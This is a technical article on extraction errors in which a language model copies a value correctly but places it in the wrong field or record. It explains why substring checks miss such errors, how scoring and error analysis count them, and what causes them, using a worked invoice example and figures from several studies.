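# Values extracted into the wrong field: how the error arises and what detects it

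## What a misassigned value is and why a substring check passes it

Structured extraction converts documents written for people into data with a fixed form, such as invoices into ledger entries or published papers into a database. The software that does this, the extractor, is now usually a large language model. A misassigned value is one that the extractor copies correctly from the document but puts in the wrong field or the wrong record. For example, it may enter the seller's name under "buyer", or one person's salary under another person's name. A substring check, a common automatic test for made-up values, searches the source for the extracted string. It passes every misassigned value because the string does occur in the source.

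An extraction starts from a source document, such as a PDF, an email or a scanned form, and a schema, which lists the fields to fill, with a type for each (text, date, number) and usually a short description. A field is one named place in the output, such as "due date"; researchers who extract events from news text call it a "role" or "slot". Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the task as y = M(x, s) in *UNIKIE-BENCH*, a benchmark of 6,133 documents. The model M receives a document image x and a schema s, and returns an output y with a value for each field.

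Fields that describe one thing form a record. A document often holds many records, and records can sit inside one another. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a project that mines papers on a type of solar cell. In its schema, each paper contains a list of cells, each cell has a list of layers, and each layer has its own name, thickness and manufacturing steps. The output is usually JSON, a plain-text notation for named values and nested groups, with entries such as `"due_date": "2 April 2026"`. Many models have a mode that only permits JSON conforming to the schema. The perovskite project uses this mode, which eliminates parsing errors.

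### One invoice as triples

Take a small invoice. Northgate Supply is the seller and Harbour Foods the buyer. The invoice date is 3 March 2026 and the due date is 2 April 2026. There are two line items, 4 units at 150.00 and 2 units at 200.00, which come to a subtotal of 1,000.00. Tax adds 200.00, for a total of 1,200.00. A correct extraction consists of eleven triples, each with a record, a field and a value:

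| Record | Field | Value |
|---|---|---|
| invoice | seller | Northgate Supply |
| invoice | buyer | Harbour Foods |
| invoice | invoice date | 3 March 2026 |
| invoice | due date | 2 April 2026 |
| line item 1 | quantity | 4 |
| line item 1 | unit price | 150.00 |
| line item 2 | quantity | 2 |
| line item 2 | unit price | 200.00 |
| invoice | subtotal | 1,000.00 |
| invoice | tax | 200.00 |
| invoice | total | 1,200.00 |

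When an extractor misassigns a value, the value in the third column appears on the invoice, but it is paired with the wrong entries in the first two columns.

### The substring check

Extractors sometimes invent values. OpenSanctions' *Here’s everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction*, an account by the makers of a sanctions database, shows a model supplying a birth date, a birthplace and a family relationship that had no basis in the source text. The obvious defence is to search the source for each extracted value and reject any that do not appear.

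That is the substring check. Write s(D, v) = 1 if the string v occurs anywhere in the document D as an unbroken run of characters, and s(D, v) = 0 if it does not. For an extraction with n triples (r₁, f₁, v₁), …, (rₙ, fₙ, vₙ), the score is the share of values that pass:

S = [s(D, v₁) + s(D, v₂) + … + s(D, vₙ)] / n

The records r and the fields f do not appear on the right-hand side, so any shuffle of the values among the triples only reorders the terms of the sum and leaves S unchanged. The correct extraction of the invoice scores 1, and so does every shuffled version of it.

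Researchers report this quantity as a metric. Ji and colleagues count an extracted value as "faithful" if they can find it in the recognised text of the page. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark for finding the passages in a transcript that give evidence of emotion, instead reports a hallucination rate, the share of predicted passages that do not occur in the transcript. Ji and colleagues call faithfulness necessary but not sufficient, because models with similar faithfulness rates differed greatly in how many fields they got right.

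A more sophisticated comparison does not help, because the argument does not depend on the match being exact. It applies to any role-blind check, meaning any check whose result does not depend on the field in which the extractor put the value. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for symptoms of colorectal cancer in clinical notes and quotes evidence for each one. Its first layer of verification combines exact matching with several measures of textual similarity, some quite sophisticated, but all of them compare the quotation with the note and none takes the name of the symptom as an input. In one case the extractor answered yes to abdominal pain and quoted a passage about bright red blood per rectum. The quotation was genuine, so it passed the first layer. A second layer, in which a language model judges whether the passage supports that particular symptom,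 caught the error.

The second layer mattered more. Of the 367 claims the system sent back for correction, 222 had failed on clinical validity, while weak, missing or ungrounded quotations accounted for only 67 flags. The clinical validity category also covers negated and outdated findings, so not all 222 are misassignments. *BatteryLake* (2026), which extracts metadata about battery-ageing experiments, includes both requirements in its definition of a grounded value: the quoted evidence must occur in the source, and it must entail the value. String search can establish only the first requirement.

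### Twenty-four assignments, one of them correct

Besides its line items, the invoice has seven fields: two for parties, two for dates and three for amounts. The parties can be assigned to their fields in 2 ways, the dates in 2 and the amounts in 6, so there are 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 assignments with a value of the right type in every field. All 24 satisfy the schema and get a perfect score from the substring check, but only one is correct. Two are wrong in all seven fields because they swap the parties, swap the dates and put every amount in the wrong amount field.

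Only 24 assignments pass if the extractor uses each value exactly once. But an extractor can also repeat a value, for instance by giving 3 March 2026 as both the invoice date and the due date. If values can repeat, 4 × 4 × 27 = 432 assignments pass. If the schema declares all seven fields as plain text, which is lazy but valid, the types no longer exclude any assignment, and 7! = 5,040 pass even without repetition.

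Careful typing prevents only some misassignments, because real schemas use the same type for different fields. The perovskite schema, for example, uses the type `Time` for both the duration of a manufacturing step and the time a cell takes to fall to 80% of its initial efficiency. A model could swap those two values and still produce JSON that is valid under the schema.

### When the same string occurs twice

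The amount 200.00 is both the unit price of the second line item and the tax, so a substring match for "200.00" does not show which of the two the extractor read. An extractor that takes the tax from the line items gets the right answer on this invoice by luck, and will probably get the wrong one on the next.

The same string also occurs inside "1,200.00". If the tax line and the second line item were removed, a tax of 200.00 would still pass because it matches the last six characters of the total. A programmer can fix this by requiring that the match not be part of a longer number. The usual "word boundary" in search patterns isn't enough, because it treats a comma as a boundary and still finds 200.00 in 1,200.00. No similar fix can distinguish the tax from the unit price, since both are complete, genuine occurrences of 200.00.

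Short values are more likely to match by accident. The quantity 2 occurs in both dates and in three of the amounts, and a wrong quantity of 3 passes because 3 appears in the date 3 March. Hooman and colleagues treat any quotation of five or fewer characters as unusable, which is reasonable for quotations, but the same rule would leave both quantities on the invoice unchecked. Loosening the comparison makes accidental matches even more likely. *SEER* strips punctuation and capitals before comparing, which is harmless for transcribed speech, but on the invoice it would turn 1,200.00 into 120000, so a total of 120,000 would pass.

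Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, measured how often string matching misleads. They studied AI agents that use a conversation with a user to fill in the parameters of a software call, such as the date in a flight booking. The parameters correspond to fields and the conversation to the source document. Of the values the agent hallucinated, meaning that the user had never supplied them for that parameter, 51.1% still occurred somewhere in the conversation. In a second, less familiar set of tasks, the figure was 56.7%. String matching also missed some properly supported values. Only 73.2% of them in the first set and 81.3% in the second occurred verbatim or after simple normalisation, because the agent had derived the rest, for example by converting "tomorrow" into a date. String matching detected hallucinated values with an AUROC of 0.670 on the first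 set and 0.731 on the second, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh attribute the accidental matches to models stitching together unrelated fragments of the context, which means that many of these hallucinated values are misassigned.

### Kinds of misassigned value

In field confusion, the value belongs to another field of the same record, as when the due date is given as the invoice date. Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026), in *Demystifying Funding*, found this error while extracting award sizes and project lengths from British research-funding calls. Their model returned the total size of a fund as the maximum award, or the maximum duration as the minimum. In every case they counted as field confusion, the correct output was an empty field, so a misassigned value does not always replace a correct one. If the invoice schema had a field for the delivery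 date, which the invoice does not give, an extractor might well fill it with 2 April 2026.

Role reversal is a type of field confusion in which two participants are swapped. If the record lists Harbour Foods as the seller and Northgate Supply as the buyer, every word in it appears on the invoice, but the ledger shows Northgate owing Harbour 1,200.00 instead of the reverse.

In a wrong-record error, the value is in the right kind of field but belongs to another entity, row or event. If the two unit prices are swapped, the invoice reads 4 at 200.00 and 2 at 150.00. These lines add up to 1,100.00 instead of 1,000.00, so checking the sum would reveal the error. *NS-ST-GraphRAG* (2026), which turns works of fiction into networks of facts, reports a case with no sum to check, in which the extraction gave each of two characters the other's sleeping quarters. In *Optimizing Data Extraction from Materials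 Science Literature*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2025) used a set of older tools to extract bandgaps, an electronic property of materials, from 200 papers. They list 14 materials whose values were interchanged with those of other materials, and 461 with a value that was in the paper but was not a bandgap. The latter error is close to field confusion, except that the number's correct field was not in the schema.

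In an output table with one row per record and one column per field, field confusion moves values between columns, and wrong-record errors move them between rows. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a test with both kinds of error, the first planted by swapping the entries of two columns and the second by swapping rows.

An extractor can also take a value from the wrong occurrence in the text. Suppose Northgate printed last year's total for the same order next to this year's, and the extractor took last year's. The field and the company would be right, but the figure would be wrong. In a schema with one record per year, this would be an ordinary wrong-record error. But the invoice schema has no field for last year's total, so rearranging the correct values can't produce this error, and the 24 assignments don't include it. Clinical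 notes offer many opportunities for the same error, since a symptom from an old problem list can appear a few lines from today's complaint.

### What the check does catch

Extraction output can contain other kinds of errors besides misassigned values. An invented value has no basis in the document. A misreading changes a value that is in the document; in tests by Ji and colleagues, a model read a tax of 2.32 as 4.32. A boundary error takes too little or too much of the right passage; OpenSanctions mentions a model that dropped the "jr" from a name. A formatting difference changes how a value is written but doesn't necessarily make it wrong.

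| Error | Example on the invoice | Substring check |
|---|---|---|
| Field confusion | due date: 3 March 2026 | passes |
| Role reversal | seller: Harbour Foods, buyer: Northgate Supply | passes |
| Wrong-record error | line item 1, unit price: 200.00 | passes |
| Wrong occurrence | total: last year's figure, if it is on the page | passes |
| Invented value | buyer: Harbour Holdings | fails |
| Misreading | total: 1,700.00 | fails |
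| Boundary too narrow | seller: Northgate | passes |
| Boundary too wide | seller: Northgate Supply plus the next word on the page | passes |
| Formatting difference | invoice date: 2026-03-03 | fails, although correct |

The "fails" entries for invention and misreading have exceptions. A misreading that drops the first digit of 150.00 leaves 50.00, which passes because it is a substring of the original. On scanned pages, the check searches text produced by character recognition. If the extractor worked from that same text, a misread digit appears in both places and the value passes. Formatting is the main source of false alarms, but some formatting failures are real errors. In an example from *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for business documents, one system returned the firm name "ALTO NORTHPOINT, LP" without its spaces, and a program searching for the firm by name might well miss it.

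The check is therefore useful against invented and misread values, but a better extractor leaves it fewer of these to catch. *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorted the errors that several models made on reports of construction accidents, and defined hallucination as a prediction that matches no substring of the report. For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, hallucinations made up 28.8% of errors when the model extracted all the causes of an accident together and 87.4% when it extracted them one at a time. For Qwen3.5 27B, a stronger model, the shares were 2.4% and 2.0%, so almost everything it got wrong was in the report. Some of these other errors were passages with the wrong boundaries, which the paper's strict scoring counts as errors, but correct passages under the wrong heading made up 6.3% of Qwen's errors when it extracted causes together and 17.6% when it extracted them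 one at a time. Across the three Llama models, the share of hallucinations also fell as model size increased.

The funding data support this. Thorne and colleagues examined 47 values that their best configuration had returned for fields that should have stayed empty. Of these, 26 were pure fabrications, and the other 21 appeared in the document or its metadata table. Of those 21, 17 were field confusions, and 4 were values they classified as hallucinations even though they could trace them to a place on the page.

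### Why people use it anyway

The check takes almost no compute and gives the same answer every time. It also needs no gold annotation, a trusted, handmade answer key, so it works on new documents that nobody has labelled. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), who work for a software vendor, add in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* that a string match does not run through a language model and so is not biased toward plausible answers. In their worked example, the extractor returns a total of 1,234.56 as 1,243.56, an error that a string search catches but a tired reader could miss. Their system also looks for the value near its printed label. Other tools, such as the one Goel and Kiraly (2025) present in *Introducing LangExtract*, attach the exact source position to each value. Because the check takes so little compute, developers can also use it as a reward when training extractors.

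Vijayvargiya and Lokesh used a substring check to label their training data, even though they were familiar with its weakness. If a parameter value looked unsupported but its exact string occurred anywhere in the user's messages, their pipeline marked the value as fine. They later found that about half of the hallucinated values in their test data occur somewhere in the conversation. A human annotator corrected the test labels, but the labels for the training set, about 16,000 examples, came from the automatic pipeline.

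## How these errors are counted and how common they are

Most extraction benchmarks report an F1 score over fields. A program compares each extracted value with the gold annotation for the same field. A value that matches is a true positive (TP), and one that doesn't match is a false positive (FP). A gold value that the extractor failed to return in its field is a false negative (FN). Precision is the share of returned values that are right, recall is the share of gold values that the extractor found, and F1 combines the two:

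F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose an extractor swaps the buyer and the seller on the Northgate invoice and gets the other nine values right. Harbour Foods under "seller" is a false positive, and the absence of Northgate Supply from that field is a false negative. The "buyer" field has the same two errors, so the swap counts as two false positives and two false negatives. An extractor that filled both fields with made-up company names instead would get the same score.

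| Output | TP | FP | FN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and seller exchanged | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Two invented company names | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Buyer and seller both blank | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Due date repeats the invoice date | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Due date also entered as a delivery date, which should be empty | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 |

Unlike the substring score, F1 falls when values swap fields. But a developer who sees an F1 of 0.82 can't tell which of the two errors caused it, and they need different remedies.

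Ji and colleagues use field-level F1 with exact matching, so a single wrong character makes the whole value count as wrong. The best of their fifteen models, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 82.4 out of 100 on documents with preset schemas and 81.7 on documents that each had their own schema. They don't break the missing 18 points down by type of error or count "field interpretation errors", in which the model finds the relevant values but assigns them to the wrong fields. One example they give is a net total returned as the gross amount. On a café receipt, another model returned "1@6.50" as the quantity, putting the unit price in the quantity field.

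Few benchmarks report misassigned values separately. *LLMStructBench* (2026) sorts errors into missing keys, missing values and wrong values, so a swap falls into the same category as a misread digit. Even the largest model in its failure analysis got at least one field wrong in about half of the test runs. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) informally lists "key-value misalignment" among the recurring errors on scanned forms and receipts but gives no count.

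### Scoring the value apart from its field

Researchers who extract events from text partly solve this problem by computing two scores. Argument identification counts a value as correct if the extractor picked the right stretch of text for the event, whatever role it assigned. Argument classification also requires the right role. If we treat the invoice's seven fields outside the line items as roles of one event, swapping the buyer and seller leaves identification at 7/7 but reduces classification to 5/7. The difference between the scores approximates the rate of role errors.

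The ratio of the classification score to the identification score is easier to interpret than the gap between them. Both scores have the same denominator, the number of predicted values plus the number of gold values, so the ratio is the share of correctly located values that also have the right role. If the scorer merges duplicates, for example when one name fills two roles, the ratio only approximates this share.

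*Utilizing Contextual Clues and Role Correlations for Enhancing Document-level Event Argument Extraction* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports identification and classification scores on RAMS, a dataset of events in English news articles with 65 kinds of role. GPT-4 scored 50.4 on identification and 42.8 on classification, so about 15% of the values it located had the wrong role. The paper's own best extractor, a smaller model trained for the task, scored 59.1 and 54.4, so 8% of the values it located had the wrong role.

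They also manually compared the output of five trained extractors with the gold annotations on 200 random examples. They counted an error as "Wrong Role" if the extractor found exactly the right text but gave it the wrong role.

| Extractor | Wrong Role | All errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Step | 46 | 275 | 17% |
| TSAR | 19 | 233 | 8% |
| TSAR with Liu and colleagues' additions | 15 | 223 | 7% |
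| PAIE | 25 | 225 | 11% |
| PAIE with Liu and colleagues' additions | 18 | 210 | 9% |

These counts probably understate field confusion. Another category, "Over-extract", covers values that an extractor returned for a role with no filler in the document. Each extractor made 45 to 64 of these errors, and some of the values may well belong to another role of the same event. All five extractors choose their answers from stretches of the document, so a substring check would pass every error in the table.

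The gap between the two scores also leaves out wrong-record errors. If an extractor takes a victim's name from a different event in the same article, the name isn't an argument of the event in question, so it fails both identification and classification, and the gap doesn't change.

### Naming an error after the edits that correct it

Das, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Error Analysis for Document-level Information Extraction*, built a program that separates role errors from wrong-record errors. It edits the extractor's records until they match the gold records, then names each error after the edits needed. They call a record a "template" and a value a "role filler".

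The program first decides which predicted record to compare with which gold record. It lists every possible pairing, including those that leave some records unpaired, and keeps the one with the highest F1. If several tie, it takes the one with the fewest errors. Two predicted line items and two gold ones allow 7 pairings, but ten of each allow more than 234 million. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the program is slow on documents with many line items and suggest a faster matching algorithm.

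The program then applies edits from a fixed list, and finally it translates the edits into 13 types of error. These are the main ones, with examples from the invoice:

| Edits | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Move the value to another field of the same record | Incorrect role | Harbour Foods as seller |
| Remove a value that would be right in the same field of another record | Wrong template | 200.00 as the unit price of line item 1 |
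| Change the field, then remove the value as belonging to another record | Wrong template and wrong role | The quantity 4 from line item 1 as the unit price of line item 2 |
| Remove a value that fits nowhere in the gold records | Spurious role filler | Harbour Holdings as buyer |
| Add a value | Missing role filler | No due date |
| Change where the value starts or ends | Span error | Northgate as seller |

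The remaining types cover duplicates, whole records that are missing or superfluous, and combinations with a partly correct value. The program measures the distance between a value and the gold text as 1 − o²/(a × b), where a and b are the lengths of the two spans and o is the length of their overlap. Identical spans have a distance of 0, and spans that don't overlap have a distance of 1. "Northgate" has 9 characters and "Northgate Supply" has 16, so their distance is 1 − 81/144, or about 0.44. A partly correct value can also be in the wrong role. For example, "Harbour" under "seller" needs a longer span and a different field, and the program records both problems as one error.

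The program therefore counts a swap of buyer and seller as two role errors, and two invented names as two spurious fillers and two missing ones. F1 does not distinguish the two cases. When a value is in the wrong record, the program deletes it there but doesn't add it to the right one, so the gap in the right record apparently also counts as a missing filler.

The pairing step can also obscure which value went wrong. Suppose the extractor swaps the two unit prices and returns 4 at 200.00 and 2 at 150.00. The program counts the prices as errors if it pairs the records by quantity, and the quantities as errors if it pairs them by price. Both pairings have the same F1 and number of errors, so the rule can't determine that the prices were swapped.

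Das and colleagues applied the tool to two neural extractors, GTT and DyGIE++, on three datasets. One dataset was MUC-4, a 1992 collection of news reports about political violence in Latin America. They also had the output of four 1992 systems on MUC-4. Missing values and missing records were the main source of error for both old and new systems. Role errors were few, and the 1992 systems made fewer of them than the neural ones. Das and colleagues concluded that assigning roles was not a major problem for modern models.

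In *MULTIMUC*, Gantt, Behzad and colleagues (2024) translated MUC-4 into Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, Korean and Russian and ran the same tool on GTT's output. Missing fillers again made up most of the errors in every language. In a test with a different extractor, ignoring the role labels raised F1 by only about 1 to 3 points.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. GTT's recall on the English MUC-4 was 40%, so it missed most of the gold values, and an extractor can't misplace a value it doesn't return. The task also had only five text fields (individual perpetrators, perpetrating organisations, targets, victims and weapons), and most of them take clearly different kinds of value. A current language model that fills nearly every field of a large schema has many more chances to put a value in the wrong one.

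### Sixty errors in UK funding notices

In a more recent count, Thorne and colleagues annotated 101 funding notices by hand for up to six fields: the minimum and maximum award, the total funding, the percentage of costs that the funder pays, and the minimum and maximum duration. This gave 489 question-answer pairs. Their model answered one question at a time, and its best configuration made 60 errors, an accuracy of 87.7%. The paper's text reports the same figure, but its summary table differs slightly.

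| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| Returned another field's value where the gold answer was null | 17 |
| Returned a fabricated value where the gold answer was null | 26 |
| Returned some other value from the notice or its metadata table where the gold answer was null | 4 |
| Returned a value that differed from the gold value | 9 |
| Returned null where the gold answer was a value | 4 |

The first three rows make up the 47 wrongly filled fields mentioned earlier. Field confusion, the first row, accounts for 28% of all errors and affects 3.5% of all answers. In 9 of the 17 cases the model confused the minimum and maximum duration, and in 4 it gave the total funding as the maximum award.

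The errors were unevenly spread across the fields. The maximum award had 24 errors in 72 answers, the two durations together had 18 in 202, and the funding percentage had 1 in 101. Thorne and colleagues attribute the maximum award errors to frequent confusion with the total funding, but their counts don't really support this, since only 4 of the 24 errors are of that kind. Confusion between the two durations explains half of the duration errors.

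They didn't run a substring check, but the counts allow an estimate of what one would do. A search over the whole source should catch about 26 of the 47 wrongly filled fields, the fabrications, and pass the other 21. The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The search includes the metadata table. Three of the 21 values occur only there, so a search of the body text alone would catch 29 and pass 18.
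- The check normalises amounts. The prompt asked for whole pounds without commas, and a raw search for "2000000" would not find "£2,000,000".
- No fabricated value matches by accident. A made-up "2 years" would pass if the notice mentioned "12 years".
- The 17 confused values occur in the notice in the form in which the model returned them. The prompt allowed the model to reword durations, so a few might fail.

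### Other counts from 2025 and 2026

Extracting data from clinical trial papers produces many wrong-record errors, because one paper reports the same measurement for several groups of patients at several times. In *EviStreams*, Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models on such papers. Their scorer pairs table rows by the values that identify them, which avoids the ambiguity between swapped prices and swapped quantities. They classified 1,003 disagreements between the models and the reference data. About two-thirds came from the reference data, differing conventions or the scoring, and 30% were model errors. Of these model errors, 138 were omissions and 160 involved the wrong treatment group, time point, cohort, denominator or regimen.

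Kosuri and colleagues found more misplaced values than missing ones, the reverse of what Das and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because, for three of their four collections, Kosuri and colleagues selected papers that covered the lowest-scoring fields. Their figures therefore reflect the mix of errors in difficult material, not how often a model errs.

The figure for receipts is lower. In *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, Pelgrom and Grahn (2025) had two models read five fields from 3,000 Swedish receipts. GPT-4o made 644 mistakes, 138 of which were failures to identify the requested information. ARIA, a model that users can run on their own hardware, made 4,858 mistakes, including 4,124 such failures. Most of these failures were blank answers. Without the blanks, 65 remain for GPT-4o and 545 for ARIA, mostly in the two amount fields, VAT and total (45 and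 521). One would expect this if the models were picking the wrong amount from the receipt, but the category could include other mistakes, so 65 and 545 are upper limits on the number of wrong-field errors.

Pelgrom and Grahn also discarded every case in which the gold answer was empty. All 17 field confusions in the funding notices were of this type, so similar errors on the receipts would not appear in these figures.

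For standard forms, there is only an upper limit on how common these errors are. Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, used GPT-5.4-mini to read scanned questionnaires on which parents and teachers rate a child's behaviours from 0 to 3. Overall accuracy was 97.5%, so about 2.5% of the answers were wrong, including any scores copied from the wrong row. With only four possible scores, the wrong row may contain the right number, and the 2.5% does not include those misreadings.

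| Study | What the count covers | Count | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorne and colleagues | Another field's value in a field that should be empty | 17 | 28% | 3.5% |
| Pelgrom and Grahn, GPT-4o | Wrong information, blanks excluded | at most 65 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Pelgrom and Grahn, ARIA | Wrong information, blanks excluded | at most 545 | 11% | 3.6% |
| Kosuri and colleagues | Wrong group, time point, cohort, denominator or regimen | 160 | about 54% of model errors | unknown |

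There is no single error rate across these studies, because the rate depends on the schema and the documents. Values are easier to confuse in a trial report with three patient groups and four follow-up visits than in a questionnaire with one printed row per question. The models and the definitions of the error also differ between studies, so the rows of the table are hard to compare directly.

Liu and colleagues list results for one event-extraction method, TabEAE, on three datasets, which allows a cleaner comparison. Of the values that TabEAE located correctly, it assigned the wrong role to about 9% on RAMS, 7% on WikiEvents, which draws on Wikipedia and related news articles, and 1% on MLEE, a set of biomedical abstracts. The error rate on one collection of documents is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same method.

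## Why extractors put a value in the wrong field

To fill a field, an extractor has to work out what the field means, find the matching value on the page and keep that value attached to the right person, row or event. Any of these steps can fail. Published examples of misassigned values usually fit several explanations, and few researchers have run experiments to tell them apart. Most of the proposed causes are therefore plausible but supported by only an example or two, and the share of errors each one causes is unknown.

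### Unclear field definitions

Suppose the invoice schema had a single field called "amount", with no description. The subtotal of 1,000.00, the tax of 200.00 and the total of 1,200.00 would all fit, so the extractor might not return the one the schema's author wanted. A description such as "total payable, including tax" leaves only 1,200.00. Splitting the field into three also helps, but only if the model interprets the names as the author intended. "Net amount", for instance, can mean the amount before tax or the amount after a discount.

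Roles in events have the same problem. Wang and Huang (2024), in *Targeted Augmentation for Low-Resource Event Extraction*, trained event extractors on very few annotated examples and used language models to write extra training sentences. The extra sentences generally improved results, but they had little effect or even did harm for events in which something changes owner. Wang and Huang attribute this to the roles "buyer", "seller" and "beneficiary" being easy to confuse, particularly when the verb is "sell" or "acquire".

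"Northgate sold the warehouse to Harbour" and "Harbour acquired the warehouse from Northgate" describe the same deal with the companies in opposite positions. An extractor that has learned to treat the grammatical subject as the buyer gets the second sentence right but records Northgate as the buyer in the first. If Harbour bought the warehouse for a subsidiary, the extractor must also decide which of the two is the buyer and which is the beneficiary. A type check can't help because the seller, buyer and beneficiary are all organisations.

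Wang and Huang reached this explanation by reading the generated sentences and the predictions, and they did not count how often buyers and sellers were swapped. They also note that precise role definitions are hard to write. The annotation guidelines define the "agent" of a founding event as the person, organisation or geopolitical entity responsible for it, and a sentence about a new company may well mention one of each.

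If unclear definitions cause errors, clearer ones should reduce them. The closest thing to a test comes from the software company SAP. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OCR or Not?*, ran models on about 1,000 supply-chain and finance documents in at least nine languages. After studying the errors, they made three changes:

- They added instructions to the prompt about accuracy, context and abbreviations.
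- They tightened the rules for the output format.
- They rewrote field descriptions that were ambiguous.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 rose from 87.3 to 89.1 on the supply-chain documents and from 66.4 to 68.6 on the finance documents with page images as input. The mean rose from 76.8 to 78.9.

Shen and colleagues made all three changes together, so the share of the gain due to the schema is unknown and could be small. One of their sample errors is an item number returned as "002" where the gold annotation has "2", and a stricter format rule might fix that without moving any value to a different field. SAP keeps the schema confidential, so outsiders can't see which descriptions changed. Even if better descriptions produced the whole gain, it would close only about 9% of the gap between 76.8 and a perfect score.

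### Fields the document leaves empty

A schema often includes a field whose value isn't in the document. The Northgate invoice, for example, has no delivery date. The correct output is then a blank, but a language model produces its output by continuing a text, and the most likely continuation of `"delivery_date":` is a date. The model may therefore fill the field with one of the two other dates on the invoice.

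An output mode that enforces the schema can make this worse. If the schema requires a date in that field and doesn't allow an empty value, the model can't give the correct answer. It has to invent a date or copy one from elsewhere in the document, and a copied date passes the substring check. Schema authors can prevent this by allowing null, the JSON notation for "no value", in every field that a document might omit.

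The clearest evidence that models fill one field with another field's value is the 17 field confusions in the UK funding notices, all in fields that should have stayed empty. For example, a notice that offers grants of "up to 24 months" gives a maximum duration but no minimum, and a model can easily enter 24 months for both.

Prompts differ in how they treat missing values. Shen and colleagues told the model to return missing values as empty strings and to skip any field it was unsure about. *CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 7,093 document-reading tasks, used an extraction prompt that told the model to fill in the schema from the image but included no instruction for missing values. Each document had its own schema, so empty fields may have been rare. Neither group tested whether an instruction for missing values reduces borrowing.

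A model that is encouraged to leave fields such as the delivery date blank when unsure will sometimes also omit a number that is in the document. In one of SAP's examples, the delivery note number 4578 appears under the heading "Supplier Detail" without its own label, and the model left the field blank.

Some event extractors handle empty roles better. DEGREE, which Wang and Huang used, writes its answer by completing a template sentence with placeholders such as "somewhere" for the location. If the text gives no location, the placeholder stays, so an empty role has a natural answer. Wang and Huang used a similar placeholder to check their synthetic training sentences. They wrote "an unspecific Place" into the description of an event with no location, so that the check would fail if the generated sentence added a location.

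### Lost layout

On a printed page, position links a label to its value. Suppose Northgate prints "Seller" and "Buyer" side by side, with each company's name underneath. Software that converts the page to plain text line by line produces "Seller Buyer Northgate Supply Harbour Foods", which puts the seller's name directly after "Buyer". A model may still pair the names and labels correctly, since two labels followed by two names is a common pattern, but the text no longer shows which name was under which label.

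*From Pixels to Pairs* tests this kind of pipeline with five small language models that receive only text. One of its datasets, FUNSD, consists of scanned forms whose answers often sit below or far from their questions. To exclude misread characters, one version of the test uses the human transcription, with the words arranged in lines by their coordinates. In that version, the best model, Qwen2.5-7B, recovered 63% of the labels, but it recovered both the label and its exact value in only 50% of cases. So about a fifth of the labels it found had a wrong or incomplete value. Misalignment accounts for at most that fifth, because it also includes values with the wrong boundaries. On clean text from CORD, a set of receipts, the same model's figures were 90% and 87%.

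The paper attributes the misalignment on FUNSD to the loss of spatial cues. This explanation is reasonable, but the paper doesn't compare the text-only models with models that take the page image as input.

It also includes a receipt on which the mechanism is visible. Character recognition put each price before the name of its item instead of after it. If a model assumes that the price follows the name, every price moves up by one row:

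| Item | Price on the receipt | Next price in the recognised text |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon Tea | 25.000 | 28.000 |
| Mike & Ike Original | 28.000 | 28.000 |
| Mike & Berry | 28.000 | 7.000 |
| Roti Keju Manis | 7.000 | 88.000 |

Every number in the last column appears on the receipt, but three of the four prices are wrong, which matches the paper's count of three corrupted item values. The second price is right only because two of the items cost the same. The last item has the receipt's total as its price.

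### Errors on intact pages

Flattening can't be the whole explanation, because models that work directly from an image of the page also make these errors. Peng and colleagues tested 17 such models and named one recurring failure "schema-axis inversion", in which the model reads the values in a table correctly but attaches them to the wrong row or column headers. They also examined attention maps, which show the parts of the image a model weights most heavily. In one extraction failure, the model focused on the relevant part of the table but still paired the schema's fields with nearby values. Attention maps are weak evidence of what a model computes, but this one suggests that the model found the right area and made the mistake afterwards.

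Peng and colleagues don't count inversions. They also deliberately kept difficult documents in the benchmark, so its scores can't show how common the error is in ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score in both tasks, with 94 out of 100 in transcription and 69 in extraction. The difference doesn't measure the effect of misassignment, because the two tasks use different documents and different scoring. The transcription score ignores word order, so it can't fall when values change places, whereas the extraction score requires the exact value in the correct field.

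*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 computer-generated pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a version photographed or otherwise recaptured. Comparing versions of the same page can separate the effect of image damage from other causes. In one example, a price quotation makes 40% of the payment due on delivery of the hardware and 20% on acceptance of the project. A model paired both percentages correctly on the clean version but attached the 20% to hardware delivery on a warped version, so the warping is the likely cause.

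The other error occurred on a clean page showing a row of skill cards. The "Prototyping" card has a score of 92, but the model returned 90, the score on the neighbouring "Visual Design" card. Both cases are single examples from an appendix, so they show only that such errors occur.

Many systems use one model to convert the page into text and another to extract the fields. If the first model gets the reading order wrong, the second may face the same problem as on the receipt. The paper's reading-order scores make this a concern. The best of its 58 models scored 75 out of 100 across the three versions, and the model with the best overall parsing score scored only 60 on reading order.

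Giving the extractor an image instead of recognised text preserves the layout, but that only helps a model that can read the image well. Shen and colleagues found fewer "schema ambiguity" errors with images alone than with recognised text, and suggest that the models make better use of the layout. However, that category also includes errors from inaccurate text recognition. The effect on overall scores was mixed. Using images instead of text raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 from 78.4 to 87.3 on the supply-chain documents but lowered it from 69.8 to 66.4 on the finance documents. The mean score of Claude 3 Opus, an older model that read these images poorly, fell from 70.1 to 50.1.

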